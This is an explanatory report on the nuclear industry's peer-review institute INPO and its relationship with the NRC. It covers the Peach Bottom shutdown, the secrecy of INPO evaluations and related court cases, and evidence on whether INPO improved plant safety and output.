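INPO's board can suspend a member, which would put the member's insurance at risk. It seems never to have done so, since every licensed operator has been a member continuously. Suspension is more useful as a threat than as a punishment, because it would cut off help and reviews to the plant that most needed them.

The NRC can close a plant, so an executive who ignores INPO risks facing the same problem later in public, under a legal order. Rees also found that utilities had supported INPO partly because they hoped to avoid stricter NRC regulation. If so, they needed to believe that the NRC would act if INPO failed.

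### The warnings at Peach Bottom

Philadelphia Electric resisted most of these forms of pressure for years. The company ran two reactors at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, downriver from Three Mile Island. INPO's president, Zack Pate, recounted the history in a January 1988 letter. The letter and many of the documents he cited are now in the NRC's public files.

In December 1984, an INPO team found clear signs that the plant was getting worse. Managers and supervisors were unwilling to correct their staff, and the plant's managers thought head office might overrule them if they tried. INPO reported this to the chief executive, James Everett, and the president, John Austin. It held its next evaluation early, in December 1985, and gave the plant a 5, the worst grade. Pate wrote to Everett that standards were "unacceptably low". The executives were so defensive at the closing meeting that INPO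 sent a special letter about it.

The company had also ignored a specific warning. In December 1983, INPO wrote to utilities about a series of mistakes with control rods and recommended that they discuss them with every operating shift. It followed up with a formal report in 1984. Peach Bottom's training coordinator put the report on the operators' required reading list, but the operations engineer took it off. In March 1986, the plant's operators mishandled control rods. An INPO specialist investigated and found that their training had covered the subject anyway and that a lack of training was probably not a major cause. Pate still met Everett and Austin privately in April and told them their operators should have been learning from other plants' mistakes.

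INPO returned in October 1986 and raised the grade to a 4, though little had changed. It counted 23 findings that repeated or carried over earlier ones, compared with 26 two years before.

The NRC was not having much more success. *Enforcement History*, an internal NRC memorandum by Gallo, lists escalated enforcement actions against Peach Bottom going back to April 1981. In June 1986 the NRC fined the company $200,000 for a series of operators' errors that it thought showed complacency. The NRC's chairman met Everett privately that November, as Pate had in the spring.

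### The shutdown and the letter to the board

Late in 1986, Philadelphia Electric hired six engineers from General Electric to work alongside its operators and make them more professional. The engineers reported the operators' behavior to the company's managers. When that achieved nothing, they told the NRC that operators were sleeping on duty. On March 31, 1987, after the first stage of an investigation had confirmed their report, the NRC ordered the company to shut down both reactors, according to *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (Stello, 1988).

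INPO's reviewers had visited the plant only five months earlier and had noticed weak supervision, but operators are unlikely to fall asleep in front of a visiting review team. The General Electric engineers, by contrast, worked on the shifts every day.

After the shutdown, Everett asked INPO for help. INPO formed a panel of four executives from other utilities and one of its own staff to advise on the company's recovery plan, but the company sent the plan to the NRC in August without properly consulting them. The plan mainly blamed people at the plant and would require operators to take courses about their attitudes and undergo psychological assessment. On August 28, Pate told a committee of the company's board that operators were much the same at every plant and that management had created the conditions at this one. He thought operators would naturally ask why their managers didn't need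 psychological screening. He warned that the plan might well satisfy the NRC, but that the improvements were unlikely to last because the company's basic approach had not changed.

In September, Austin told Pate that a consulting firm had found that the problems were unique to Peach Bottom. The next day, the consulting firm's president told Pate that the problems came from head office, and that he had said so to Everett and Austin weeks before. The company presented its version to the NRC's commissioners on September 14, and they rejected it. The chairman, Lando Zech, told the executives that he needed to see results before he would consider a restart.

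INPO evaluated the plant again that month and gave it another 5. In October it also reviewed the head office. When the team presented its results, Everett asked, in effect, why they were telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised.

In December, after a long argument with Austin, Pate got permission for an INPO manager to read the company's interviews with staff about the months before the shutdown. At least one interviewee described a time when everyone in the control room was asleep. Others mentioned video games, and fights with rubber bands and paper balls.

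Pate wrote to the chairman of the board's committee on January 11, 1988. He called the situation "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and wrote that the company's leaders had let a culture of ignoring problems develop. Shift supervisors and the plant manager had lost their jobs, but apparently nobody at head office had. He advised the board that neither moving the same managers into new positions nor hiring one senior outsider would solve this. He also objected to the many extra inspectors and committees in the recovery plan, some of which the company seemed to have added to please the NRC. He thought they would make the plant's own managers feel less responsible.

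Pate sent a copy of the letter for every director. He also asked Everett to give it to Peach Bottom's other owners and to NEIL, and to let senior NRC officials read it. With that one letter, he used most of the pressure available to INPO short of suspension.

Austin forwarded the letter to the NRC on January 29, with a note that it raised "no new substantive issues". He resigned five days later, according to Three Mile Island Alert (2019), a campaign group. A new chief executive replaced Everett that spring.

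### Whether INPO or the NRC moved the company

INPO pressed Philadelphia Electric for 27 months before the shutdown without much effect. It repeatedly briefed the company's chief executive, Everett, gave the plant the worst possible grade and told NEIL. Everett still hadn't given in by early 1986, which suggests that shame before his peers wasn't enough. But the NRC's fines and reprimands had started earlier and hadn't worked either.

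The shutdown order had a much greater effect because it was so expensive. The NRC's commissioners didn't vote to allow a restart until April 1989. By then the shutdown had cost the company about $250 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. That figure includes the company's share of a $1.25 million fine, which was the largest in the NRC's history but a tiny part of the total.

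INPO probably had more influence on what the company did next. It had blamed head office since 1984, and Austin left about three weeks after Pate's letter to the board. However, Zech had also criticised the company's leadership, and in September a trade newsletter had reported speculation that he wanted the top executives to go. The directors were hearing much the same thing from INPO and Zech while two idle reactors cost the company money every day. Pate's letter may well have decided the matter, but the board probably would not have acted on it if the plant had still been running.

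### New reactor companies

INPO now has to persuade companies that have never belonged to it. In April 2026, Natura Resources was the only one of the nine companies in the Department of Energy's pilot programme to have joined INPO's supplier programme. Oklo told Camacho it hoped to join as early as this year. Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission and Last Energy said membership was possible. Radiant Industries and Terrestrial Energy replied without saying whether they would join, and Antares Nuclear and Valar Atomics didn't reply.

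The newcomers have some reasonable objections. INPO developed its methods for large conventional plants, as Place acknowledges, and a company with one small reactor might struggle to host 20 reviewers for two weeks. Aalo, which is waiting to see what the NRC will require, says it already uses INPO's best practices. Many would-be developers are still years from generating electricity. Scott Morris, the former NRC official, told Camacho that newcomers also haven't seen how INPO makes a plant more reliable, so they are more likely to consider it red tape.

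Place said INPO had signed confidentiality agreements with seven more companies and was in early talks with another five. INPO has also invited newcomers to join a committee that advises it on what new plants need. TerraPower, which became a member in July, is not one of the nine pilot companies.

Aalo and Oklo, two of the pilot companies that were outside INPO's supplier programme in April, have since started test reactors. Aalo's reactor in Idaho achieved criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, early on July 4. World Nuclear News' *Criticality for fourth US microreactor to meet 4 July deadline* (2026) counted it as the fourth small reactor authorised by the Department of Energy to do so by President Trump's target date. Oklo announced in August that its reactor in Texas had also gone critical, according to World Nuclear News' *US test reactors achieve milestones* (2026). By November,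 five reactor designs had gone critical since June, according to POWER Magazine's *A Syzygy in Nuclear Energy* (2026).

These first tests are much less dangerous than running a power plant. The Department of Energy (2026) described Aalo's as a "zero-power" demonstration, meaning the reactor produced almost no heat. Such a reactor builds up very little radioactive material, so a full plant evaluation would be excessive. But Three Mile Island also released little radioactivity, and it still damaged the whole industry. Established operators therefore have reason to care about a mishap at a small test reactor, and Place told Camacho that the whole industry is at risk if the newcomers stay out.

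The newcomers have fewer reasons to care about the established operators. Retrospective premiums under the Price-Anderson Act apply only to reactors that can generate at least 100 megawatts of electricity, so the owner of a single microreactor would owe nothing for an accident elsewhere. The head of a start-up may also care more about what investors think than what utility executives think. Insurers use INPO's practices to help decide which reactors to cover and what to charge, so they could change this once the companies start to build commercial plants.

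The NRC plans to reduce inspections at existing plants, whose operators all belong to INPO. Its chairman proposes relying on the industry's own safety culture, but INPO's pressure achieved little at Peach Bottom until the NRC stepped in. INPO now monitors plants continuously, so it might notice a decline like Peach Bottom's sooner. The NRC will still be able to close a plant, but with fewer inspections it will depend more on INPO and the plant's own workers to find out when it should.

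## What is kept confidential and who may see it

The NRC's inspectors may read INPO's report on a plant, but they can't take it away or use it as grounds for a penalty. The public can't read it. INPO regards its evaluations as private dealings with its members and has mostly left any sharing to the company under review. Philadelphia Electric, for example, shared its evaluations with NEIL.

### Who sees what

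*NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by GAO, the audit agency of Congress, describes who received INPO's documents at the time. The NRC's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2007) covers what INPO shares with the regulator. Andersen's *Updated Memorandum of Agreement* (2010) explains that the 2010 revision only changed a product's name. The NRC's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2013) and its December 2020 successor may differ in other ways.

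| Who | What they can see |
| --- | --- |
| The plant's managers and the utility's chief executive | The evaluation report, the grade and the comments INPO makes only in person |
| Other members | Event reports, and the grades INPO discusses at the chief executives' annual meeting |
| NEIL, which insures the plants against damage | Evaluation reports and grades |
| Companies that insure plants against claims from the public | No evaluation reports, as of 1991 |
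| The NRC | Evaluation reports, to read but not to keep; event reports, on its internal network |
| The public | Performance figures for the whole industry and each plant's total radiation exposure |

GAO wrote that INPO gave evaluation reports to "member utilities", but did not say whether one utility could read another's. NEIL, the insurer that would pay to repair a plant, could read INPO's assessment of it, but the insurers that would compensate the plant's neighbours could not.

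### What inspectors may do with a report

Until 1990 the NRC largely let its resident inspectors decide which INPO evaluations to read. That April, a House subcommittee complained that the NRC had given the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire a full-power licence without reviewing certain INPO reports on its safety. The NRC replied that it didn't need to read every INPO document, because plants must report significant safety problems to it anyway. By August it had decided that reading all the evaluations would be prudent.

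The NRC put the new rules in its Field Policy Manual No. 9. A plant's senior resident inspector must read each evaluation promptly, compare it with the NRC's own results and check that the plant has reported any significant safety issue. The inspector's supervisor, called a section chief, should read it during a site visit. Neither may keep the evaluation or copy it for colleagues.

The ban on keeping reports probably has to do with the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request a federal agency's records. NRC staff told GAO that they would have to release an INPO report in their possession if the law required it, whatever the agreement with INPO said. If an inspector reads a report at the plant and hands it back, the NRC has nothing to release. The 2007 agreement also lets NRC managers read final reports at INPO's offices in Atlanta, and it treats WANO's peer reviews the same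 way.

According to the manual, INPO's findings "should not normally be referenced or followed-up by the NRC", except that the NRC should independently follow up a significant safety issue. Under the 2007 agreement, which is narrower, the NRC pursues correction of a finding only when the safety problem is significant and the agency has no other reasonable way to meet its legal duties.

This restraint makes sense because INPO compares a plant with the best in the industry. If inspectors enforced its findings, practices that INPO merely thought desirable would in effect become law, and utilities would press INPO to ask for less. But the rule also means that an inspector who learns of a minor weakness from INPO should normally leave it alone, and minor weaknesses can add up. NRC staff could not give GAO any example of a safety problem they had followed up because of an INPO evaluation. They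 said resident inspectors usually knew about such problems already. That may be true, but inspectors who read the reports only because they had to would probably say the same.

INPO's documents can still come out in a licensing dispute, because the parties must disclose anything relevant to a contested issue and can subpoena INPO. The duty to disclose probably explains why a lawyer for the operator of Three Mile Island sent the NRC a copy of the operator's letter to INPO in 1984.

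### The argument for secrecy

INPO officials gave GAO several reasons for keeping evaluations private. The reports mostly list the ways a plant falls short of excellence, so even a good plant can look bad to a reader who doesn't know the standard. Staff would speak less freely if their remarks might end up in a newspaper. A utility that had to defend itself in public might stop trying to exceed the legal requirements. INPO would also begin to look like a second regulator.

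Publication could also cost a company money. Lenders, shareholders and lawyers for anyone suing the company would want to know about a grade of 4. State officials might cite it when deciding whether customers should pay for a long shutdown. The company would then have good reason to dispute every finding. The operator of Three Mile Island disputed a finding about pocket dosimeters even in private. A reviewer on loan from another utility would know that one harsh sentence could cost a colleague's company millions of dollars.

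Pate's blunt letters about Peach Bottom partly support this view, since he might have used softer words if the public were going to read them. But the company's executives were not open with INPO, even with confidentiality. How openly people speak seems to depend at least as much on how their managers treat bad news as on who else will hear it.

### The argument against it

Almost nobody outside the industry can check INPO's work. If reviewers miss a serious fault or grade a plant too generously, only a few NRC staff could notice. Even researchers working for the government may get little help. Stoneturn Consultants, who wrote a 2011 white paper for a federal commission on nuclear waste, could not get a meeting with anyone at INPO, though they had only eight weeks for the whole study.

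The public also bears part of the cost of a mistake, because any losses beyond what the Price-Anderson system covers would fall on the victims or on taxpayers.

The secrecy of INPO's reports matters more when the NRC inspects less because of INPO's evaluations. In 1981 the NRC sent special teams to ten plants to examine their management. It then cut these inspections to three to six a year, because INPO had started similar evaluations that NRC staff considered more thorough. A confidential report therefore replaced a government one at several plants each year. The loss may have been small, since one of these NRC teams visited Davis-Besse in the summer of 1984 and did not foresee the equipment failures that later disabled its feedwater system.

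GAO found a similar problem with warnings to the industry. The NRC publishes information notices when an event at one plant may matter to others. In about 12 cases over two years, it decided against a notice because INPO had already sent out a confidential report. In February 1990, for example, NRC staff were drafting a notice about badly adjusted relief valves at three plants, but dropped it when INPO issued its own report. INPO's report warned the plants, but the public never learned that the NRC considered the fault a possible problem elsewhere. GAO recommended that the NRC issue such notices regardless of what INPO had done. The 2007 agreement partly follows this recommendation, as it doesn't let the NRC withhold a notice solely because INPO has covered the subject.

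These 12 cases should be weighed against the roughly 90 notices the NRC was issuing each year, and plants' own reports of the events were mostly public. But the NRC relies heavily on what operators find. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?*, by the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group very critical of the NRC, quotes a GAO report that operators were the first to identify all 16 significant events the NRC reported for 1993. Both sides could cite this reliance, since it makes the industry's findings more valuable to the public but also gives the NRC a strong reason not to discourage operators from sharing them.

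### Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC

The Critical Mass Energy Project, the nuclear campaign of the consumer group Public Citizen, tried to obtain INPO's documents through the Freedom of Information Act. In response to a 1982 request, the NRC identified two kinds of INPO event report in its files. A 1984 request led to the court case. The documents in dispute were the event reports that INPO sent to all its members and gave to the NRC voluntarily, not plant evaluations.

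The Act has nine exemptions. The NRC relied on Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information from outside the government. In a 1974 case about national parks, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, had ruled that such information was confidential if releasing it would do either of two things:

- impair the government's ability to obtain similar information in future; or
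- cause substantial harm to the competitive position of whoever had supplied it.

The NRC argued that publication would impair its supply of information. But it had the legal power to demand such reports, so INPO could not simply stop supplying them. The NRC's supporters therefore had to show that the reports would get worse if their authors expected the public to read them. The district court ruled for the NRC in 1986. The next year, a panel of the appeals court sent the case back for more evidence on whether the reports would get worse, and INPO joined the case as a party. The district court ruled for the NRC again in 1990, and an appeals panel reversed it again, as the Department of Justice's *Significant New Decisions* (1991) reported.

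Two of that panel's three judges suggested that the full court reconsider the 1974 test. On August 21, 1992, the full court ruled for the NRC by seven votes to four. According to the Department of Justice's *New Leading Case Under Exemption 4* (1992), the court kept the 1974 test for information that businesses must provide. Information provided voluntarily would be confidential if it was "of a kind that the provider would not customarily release to the public". INPO did not publish its event reports, so they easily met this standard, and nobody had to prove that publication would make them worse.

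The four dissenting judges objected that the new rule departed from precedent and conflicted with the Act's main purpose of disclosure. They also thought the court should have considered what kind of information the requester wanted, according to ELR's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992). This last objection is strong because the same rule would protect both a company's sales figures and a warning about a faulty safety valve, although the public has a much better claim to the warning.

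In March 1993, the Supreme Court declined to review the decision. The Department of Justice's *Supreme Court Lets Critical Mass Stand* (1993) told agencies to treat information as voluntary unless they had actually used their power to require it. An agency could therefore keep a report from the public more easily if it asked for the report instead of demanding it.

The Supreme Court replaced the test in 2019, in a case about food-stamp sales at individual grocery shops. It voted six to three to reject the framework that the appeals court had built in 1974 and 1992, according to FDLI's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2020). The Department of Justice's *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) explains that commercial information is now confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy.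 Companies no longer have to show substantial competitive harm, even for information the government requires them to submit. The Congressional Research Service's *When Does the Government Have to Disclose Private Business Information* (2019) suggested that this might make some companies more willing to share information.

INPO's event reports would probably meet the new test too, because INPO keeps them private and the NRC has agreed to protect them. A 2016 amendment to the Act may help requesters a little, since it generally requires an agency to foresee some harm from disclosure before it uses an exemption. The 1992 case did not involve plant evaluations, and requesters can't get those from the NRC as long as its inspectors hand them back.

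### The leaked evaluations of 1993

Public Citizen obtained leaked evaluations the year after it lost in court. On December 15, 1993, it published a comparison of INPO's reports with the NRC's assessments at 56 facilities and concluded that the two often disagreed. Six days later, Howard Metzenbaum, a senator from Ohio, wrote to the NRC's chairman, Ivan Selin, to complain that the NRC had sometimes been much more tolerant than INPO. He cited Davis-Besse, in his own state, as an example.

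The NRC reviewed its work at Davis-Besse and replied in April, comparing INPO's January 1993 evaluation with its own published assessment, which covered December 1991 to June 1993 (NRC, 1994). Public Citizen said that the NRC had not addressed three of INPO's five findings and had contradicted the other two.

| INPO's finding | Public Citizen's view | The NRC's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak teamwork and communication in simulated emergencies | Unaddressed | Inspectors had noted similar problems, which caused only a few events |
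| Late or missing entries in INPO's database of equipment failures | Unaddressed | INPO requires these entries and the NRC does not |
| Poor checks on the accuracy of workers' dosimeters | Unaddressed | True, but of minor importance |
| Radiation technicians unaware of lessons from overexposures at other plants | Contradicted | INPO had tested a limited sample on one report |
| Too little testing of workers' radiation safety skills in training | Contradicted | Inspectors had also seen poor work practices |

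The NRC concluded that the two assessments were in "substantial agreement". It pointed out that Public Citizen had compared different kinds of document. INPO's report listed the faults a team had found in two weeks, while the NRC's assessment summarised 12 to 24 months of inspections and gave only examples, so it could omit faults that inspectors knew about.

The NRC was also right that some of the findings were minor. In the dosimeter checks, only 2 of 180 beta radiation readings had errors above the plant's limit of 50 per cent, at 52 and 54 per cent. The plant lowered the limit to 40 per cent anyway. INPO's finding about the technicians was harder to reconcile with the NRC's assessment, which had called the training of radiation protection staff "excellent", though a training programme can be good overall and still neglect one subject.

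The NRC's answer on teamwork was less convincing. The one inspection report it quoted as evidence of poor communication dealt with events in April 1993, when operators accidentally sent more than 13,000 gallons of reactor coolant to a storage tank. INPO had pointed out the weakness in January, but the NRC noticed a similar problem only after it had contributed to the April events.

The two bodies also differed more on worker training than the NRC admitted. INPO's team had seen instructors coach trainees during a practical test. One trainee passed with 95 per cent even though he had taken off his outer gloves and then searched through a bin of contaminated rubbish. The NRC had not identified any weakness in this training. It had blamed poor practices by inexperienced workers, and now argued that this "implied" a training problem.

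The NRC played down the findings partly because none appeared in the executive summary of INPO's report. But that summary covered only strengths, so their absence is little evidence of how serious INPO thought the weaknesses were. The NRC also dismissed the late database entries as a matter for INPO. That was legally correct, but other plants used the database to learn which equipment was failing.

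The comparison also raises a question about one of INPO's figures. INPO reported about 265 cases of workers being contaminated with radioactive material, against a goal of 50 or fewer. The NRC's documents give the same figure for 1991 but only about 45 for 1992, the year before INPO's visit. INPO may have deliberately chosen 1991 because that year included a refuelling outage, when contamination is more common, or it may have used an old number. Outsiders could ask about this only because someone had leaked the report.

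Public Citizen quoted INPO's findings accurately, as the NRC acknowledged, and showed that the public assessments left out weaknesses INPO had found. It did not show that the NRC had overlooked anything dangerous at Davis-Besse. The NRC argued reasonably that it had not, but it was judging its own work and examined only one of the 56 facilities in its reply. Agreement between INPO and the NRC was also weak evidence that the plant was safe, since both later missed the corrosion that workers discovered there in 2002.

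While checking Public Citizen's claims, the NRC found by accident that the section chief responsible for Davis-Besse had never read INPO's evaluation, although the rules had called for it since 1990. The same had happened at other sites. The lapse probably did no harm at Davis-Besse, because the resident inspector had read the report and had written in March 1993 that the plant was dealing with every significant safety issue in it. But the NRC's reading of INPO's evaluations was the only regular outside check on them, and without the leak the NRC might not have noticed that its supervisors were skipping it. Public Citizen told Metzenbaum that INPO planned to sue the group and to punish any employees who had released the reports.

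## Whether peer review made plants perform better

Outsiders can't read INPO's evaluations, but they can see that American plants have improved a great deal since INPO began work, by almost every published measure. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chair, told Camacho that today's high levels of safety and reliability "are possible because of what INPO does". In 2010, utility officials gave Claims Journal much the same explanation for the plants' rising output. They may be right, but the NRC, the plants' owners and the electricity market also changed over the same period, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement is due to INPO.

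### The trends since 1980

Rothwell and Rust collected figures for the 1980s for *A Dynamic Programming Model of U.S. Nuclear Power Plant Operations* (1995), an economic study of when utilities choose to run, refuel or close a reactor. Taylor and Wolak followed the plants' output up to 2010 in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (2012). The NRC reports workers' radiation doses every year. The capacity factor in the table is the electricity a plant generates as a share of what it would generate running constantly at full power.

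| Measure | Earlier | Later | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unplanned automatic scrams per plant | 7.4 in 1980 | 1.6 in 1990 | Rothwell and Rust |
| Unplanned starts of safety systems per plant | 1.3 in 1985 | 0.7 in 1990 | Rothwell and Rust |
| Average time between unplanned outages | 26 days before Three Mile Island | 53 days after it | Rothwell and Rust |
| Capacity factor | 59.8% in 1980, 66.1% in 1990 | Almost 91% in 2010 | Rothwell and Rust; Taylor and Wolak |
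| Workers' combined radiation dose per reactor | 199 person-rem in 1995 | 68 in 2013, 53 in 2024 | NRC; NRC; NRC |

The capacity factor has stayed at about 90 per cent since 2010, and a typical reactor now runs for more than a year between unplanned scrams. The NRC put 90 of 95 reactors in its highest performance category for 2025, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. The other five had to resolve one or two items of low safety significance.

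The trend is less clear for the most serious events because there are so few of them. The NRC reported 16 significant events for 1993, about one for every seven reactors. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* reports that the Union of Concerned Scientists, which is often critical of the NRC, examined 14 "near-misses" at American plants in 2010, about the same rate. The two counts use different definitions, so they don't prove that progress stopped, but they suggest that serious events may not have declined as steadily as scrams.

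### Safety and output

The capacity factor measures output, which a plant can raise without becoming any safer. If a plant runs for O days between refuelling outages that last R days, and nothing else stops it, its capacity factor is O/(O + R). The median refuelling outage lasted more than 18 weeks in 1982, and by 2017 the average was 33 days. For a plant that refuels after every 18 months of operation, this change alone would raise the highest possible capacity factor from about 81 to 94 per cent.

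Safety and output can move in opposite directions. Refuelling outages lasted about eight weeks in the mid-1970s. Their length more than doubled after Three Mile Island, and the industry mainly blamed the additional inspections, repairs and modifications that the NRC required. If that work was useful, it made plants safer while they produced less.

Scrams are a better measure of safety, though they also cost the owner money. Each one means something went wrong while the reactor was running and safety equipment had to respond. But scrams reveal only faults that disturb a running plant, and the corrosion at Davis-Besse grew for years without shutting the reactor down.

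Radiation dose, a measure of plant workers' safety, has fallen for both types of American reactor. Between 1995 and 2024, the average dropped from 256 to 95 person-rem for boiling water reactors and from 170 to 32 for pressurised water reactors. Stoneturn Consultants found that only five workers at all US plants received more than two rem in 2008, when the legal limit was five rem. These are achievements, but they are weak evidence about the risk of a meltdown, because a manager who postpones an inspection near the reactor lowers the workers' dose and may also raise the plant's output.

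INPO combines several of these measures, including the capacity factor, the rate of scrams and the energy lost to unplanned problems, into an index. Taylor and Wolak report that the index almost doubled between 1995 and 2004. It is useful to a chief executive who cares about both safety and output, but a researcher who wants to know whether accidents became less likely would have to examine its components separately.

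### Stricter regulation

Tighter regulation by the NRC is the most obvious alternative explanation for the improvement of the 1980s. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required changes to operator training, control room instruments and cooling systems. It hired 146 inspectors, according to The Nation. In 1979 it imposed about one fine for every 14 plants, averaging $25,000. Ten years later it imposed about one per plant, averaging $84,000 after adjusting for inflation.

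Rothwell and Rust credit these stricter rules with the fall in scrams. They also cite a study by David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, which found that the average time between unplanned outages had doubled. Taylor and Wolak cite the same study but call INPO "a major factor" in the industry's improvement. The study can't separate the effects of INPO and stricter regulation, because it compares outages before and after an accident that led to both.

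The study's details don't do much to show whether INPO caused the improvement either. Most of the improvement came several years after the accident, and it was largest at the plants that had been least reliable. INPO's grades, introduced in the mid-1980s, could have produced this pattern by embarrassing the worst performers. But the NRC also concentrated on weak plants, and the modifications it required took years to install. Some of the plants with the worst records had probably also been unlucky, and their records would have improved even if nobody had done anything.

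Researchers can study the NRC's effect more directly than INPO's because the NRC took longer to review some reactors' operating licences than others. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) found that reactors with longer reviews later had fewer reportable safety events, even after controlling for many other differences. This is only a correlation, since longer reviews may go along with newer designs or more careful owners. Still, there is no similar study of INPO, because every operator joined.

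One piece of evidence from the 1990s counts against the NRC being the only cause of the improvement. Congress pressed the agency to go easier on the industry, and the agency's fines fell sharply by the end of the decade, but the capacity factor kept rising. The Nation describes this period as one of declining nuclear safety culture, which output figures can't disprove. The equipment and training that the NRC had already required also stayed in place, so plants could have kept benefiting from earlier regulation.

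### Experience and the closure of weak plants

People who run a machine for decades usually get better at it. Benson's *Unbundling the Atom* (2019) analysed records of 592 reactors worldwide from 1970 to 2017. It measured availability, the share of its maximum output that a plant could have supplied, whether or not the grid needed it. Availability at a given reactor rose by an average of about 0.29 percentage points a year, or roughly nine points over three decades.

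The American capacity factor rose by about 31 points between 1980 and 2010, so the worldwide trend would explain less than a third of the increase. However, measuring from 1980 exaggerates the improvement, because many plants were still making changes after Three Mile Island. By one estimate, NRC-ordered shutdowns in 1979 led to lost output equal to 12 per cent of the industry's capacity. The worldwide trend also includes the effects of better equipment and, since 1992, WANO's reviews, so it doesn't measure experience alone.

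The effect of experience is also hard to separate from the effect of INPO's work, since INPO exists partly to spread experience. Sharing experience may have helped France, whose plants used to be more reliable than American ones. A 1993 economic study, which Benson discusses, attributed this to France's standard designs and its single national operator, which could easily pass lessons from one plant to another. INPO tries to pass lessons between companies that would otherwise each learn alone.

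But France later fell far behind, although it still had one operator and fairly standard designs. Between 2009 and 2018, French reactors lost 8.9 per cent of their potential output to unplanned problems within the plants' control, compared with 1.9 per cent in the United States, 1.5 per cent in South Korea and 0.9 per cent in China. WANO had reviewed plants in all these countries. Peer review therefore didn't guarantee a reliable fleet, and plants outside the United States could be at least as reliable as INPO's members.

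Closing weak plants also raises the average, but too few closed to account for much of the improvement. Rothwell and Rust list five reactors that closed within about seven years of each other, each more than ten years before its licence expired. If 5 out of 111 reactors had capacity factors 30 points below the rest, closing them would raise the average by less than one and a half points. Benson also found that individual reactors improved.

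### Consolidation and financial incentives

Early in INPO's history, most nuclear utilities owned only one or two reactors. Many of these companies later merged, sold their plants or hired a larger company to run them. The number of operators fell from 45 in 1995 to 25 by about 2012, according to Taylor and Wolak. A company with many reactors can move good managers between them and use the same procedures everywhere. Exelon, then the largest operator, sold its methods to other owners as the "Exelon way".

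Owners also came to gain more from running their plants well. Traditionally, state regulators set electricity prices so that a utility could recover its costs, and a utility whose reactor ran badly could usually charge customers for the replacement power. Some states began to reward better performance in the 1980s. From 1988, for example, the owner of the Diablo Canyon plant in California received a fixed price for each unit of electricity the plant produced. From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold almost half of the country's reactors to companies that had to earn their money in those markets.

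Scrams had fallen by almost 80 per cent by 1990, nine years before the first of these sales, so the sales can't have caused that fall. Most of the rise in the capacity factor came after 1990, when INPO was already more than ten years old. INPO may have needed that long to change how plants were run, but owners' incentives could also explain much of the rise.

### Studies that credit INPO

Camacho cites 1998 MIT research as evidence that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. This appears to be Khan's master's thesis, *The impact of INPO on plant performance and operations* (1998). Khan built a computer simulation of how information flows through INPO and the rest of the industry, then connected it to an existing simulation of a nuclear utility.

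Simulations of this kind track quantities that affect one another over time. Better maintenance might reduce breakdowns, for example, and fewer breakdowns would leave the staff more time for maintenance. A little useful advice could then have a large effect after several years. This is a plausible account of how INPO might help, and a simulation can test whether the steps are consistent. But the result depends on how much its builder assumes a plant learns from INPO's reports, and nobody can check that result against an American nuclear industry without INPO. The thesis is therefore much weaker evidence than a comparison of real plants would be.

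For his book, Joseph Rees read dozens of INPO's reports and learned from executives how they reacted to their grades. "We all want to be a one," one chief executive told him. This evidence shows that INPO influenced the people who controlled the plants' budgets, which scram rates could not show. It doesn't show how much safer the plants became as a result, or what the same executives would have done under pressure from the NRC alone.

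The Peach Bottom case illustrates the difficulty. Taylor and Wolak, drawing on Rees, write that a panel of executives formed by INPO resolved the dispute and led to the departure of the company's top managers. They don't mention that the NRC had already shut the plant down, so a reader who knew only their account would conclude that INPO had succeeded by itself.

INPO's grades and NEIL's premiums would be much better data. A researcher could test whether plants with poor grades later had more serious events, and whether they improved faster than similar plants with slightly better grades. Both sets of data are confidential, and there seems to be no published study that uses either to measure INPO's effect.

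### What the sale of reactors shows

The best statistical evidence comes from the sale of reactors to independent companies. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2012) uses monthly records going back to 1970 to compare reactors that utilities sold with reactors they kept, before and after the sales. Anything that affected both groups equally, such as a new NRC rule, drops out of this comparison. Operating performance rose by 10 per cent, mainly because outages became shorter. A preliminary version from 2011 also found that consolidation explained very little of the gain.

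But the sales can't explain most of the national trend. They involved 48 of 103 reactors, so if output at those reactors rose by about 10 percentage points, the average for all 103 rose by just under 5 points. The national capacity factor rose by about 25 points between 1990 and 2010, so the sales account for perhaps a fifth of that. The rest could be due to INPO, experience, earlier incentive schemes or other factors.

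Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, used the same kind of comparison to study safety, which some people had feared the new owners would compromise to save money. She looked at fires, workers' radiation doses, serious enforcement actions by the NRC and unplanned power changes that indicated a malfunction. She found that safety improved after the sales, even though the reactors produced more electricity. She suggests that the new owners took better care of their plants because a safety problem could lead to a long and expensive shutdown.

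The sales' effect on safety is much less certain than their effect on output. Hausman (2014), writing on a London School of Economics blog, calls the estimates "noisy" because unsafe events are rare. A later re-analysis, *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what it described as problems with the data and methods of such studies. It found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns, which was no longer statistically significant when 2008 and 2009 were left out. The sales probably didn't make plants less safe, but they may not have made them safer.

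None of these studies can measure INPO's contribution or the NRC's, because the sold reactors and the others all belonged to INPO and were all regulated by the NRC. The studies do show that INPO's reviews had left a lot of room for improvement in output, since a change of owner still made plants run noticeably better nearly twenty years after INPO's founding.

INPO may also have made the sales more effective. When Benson extended the comparison to other countries, he found large gains from opening electricity markets in the United States and Canada and little or none elsewhere. INPO works with plants in both countries, and its advice may have helped owners who suddenly had a reason to improve. Benson did not test this idea, and the countries he compared differ in many other ways. His own hypothesis was that reforms work best when owners can keep the money they gain.

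Hausman's explanation also depends on a strict regulator, because owners fear a long shutdown only if the regulator is willing to order one. She warns that her results might not hold if regulation became weaker. An owner who expects to close a plant soon also has less reason to pay for repairs.

### What a clean record proves

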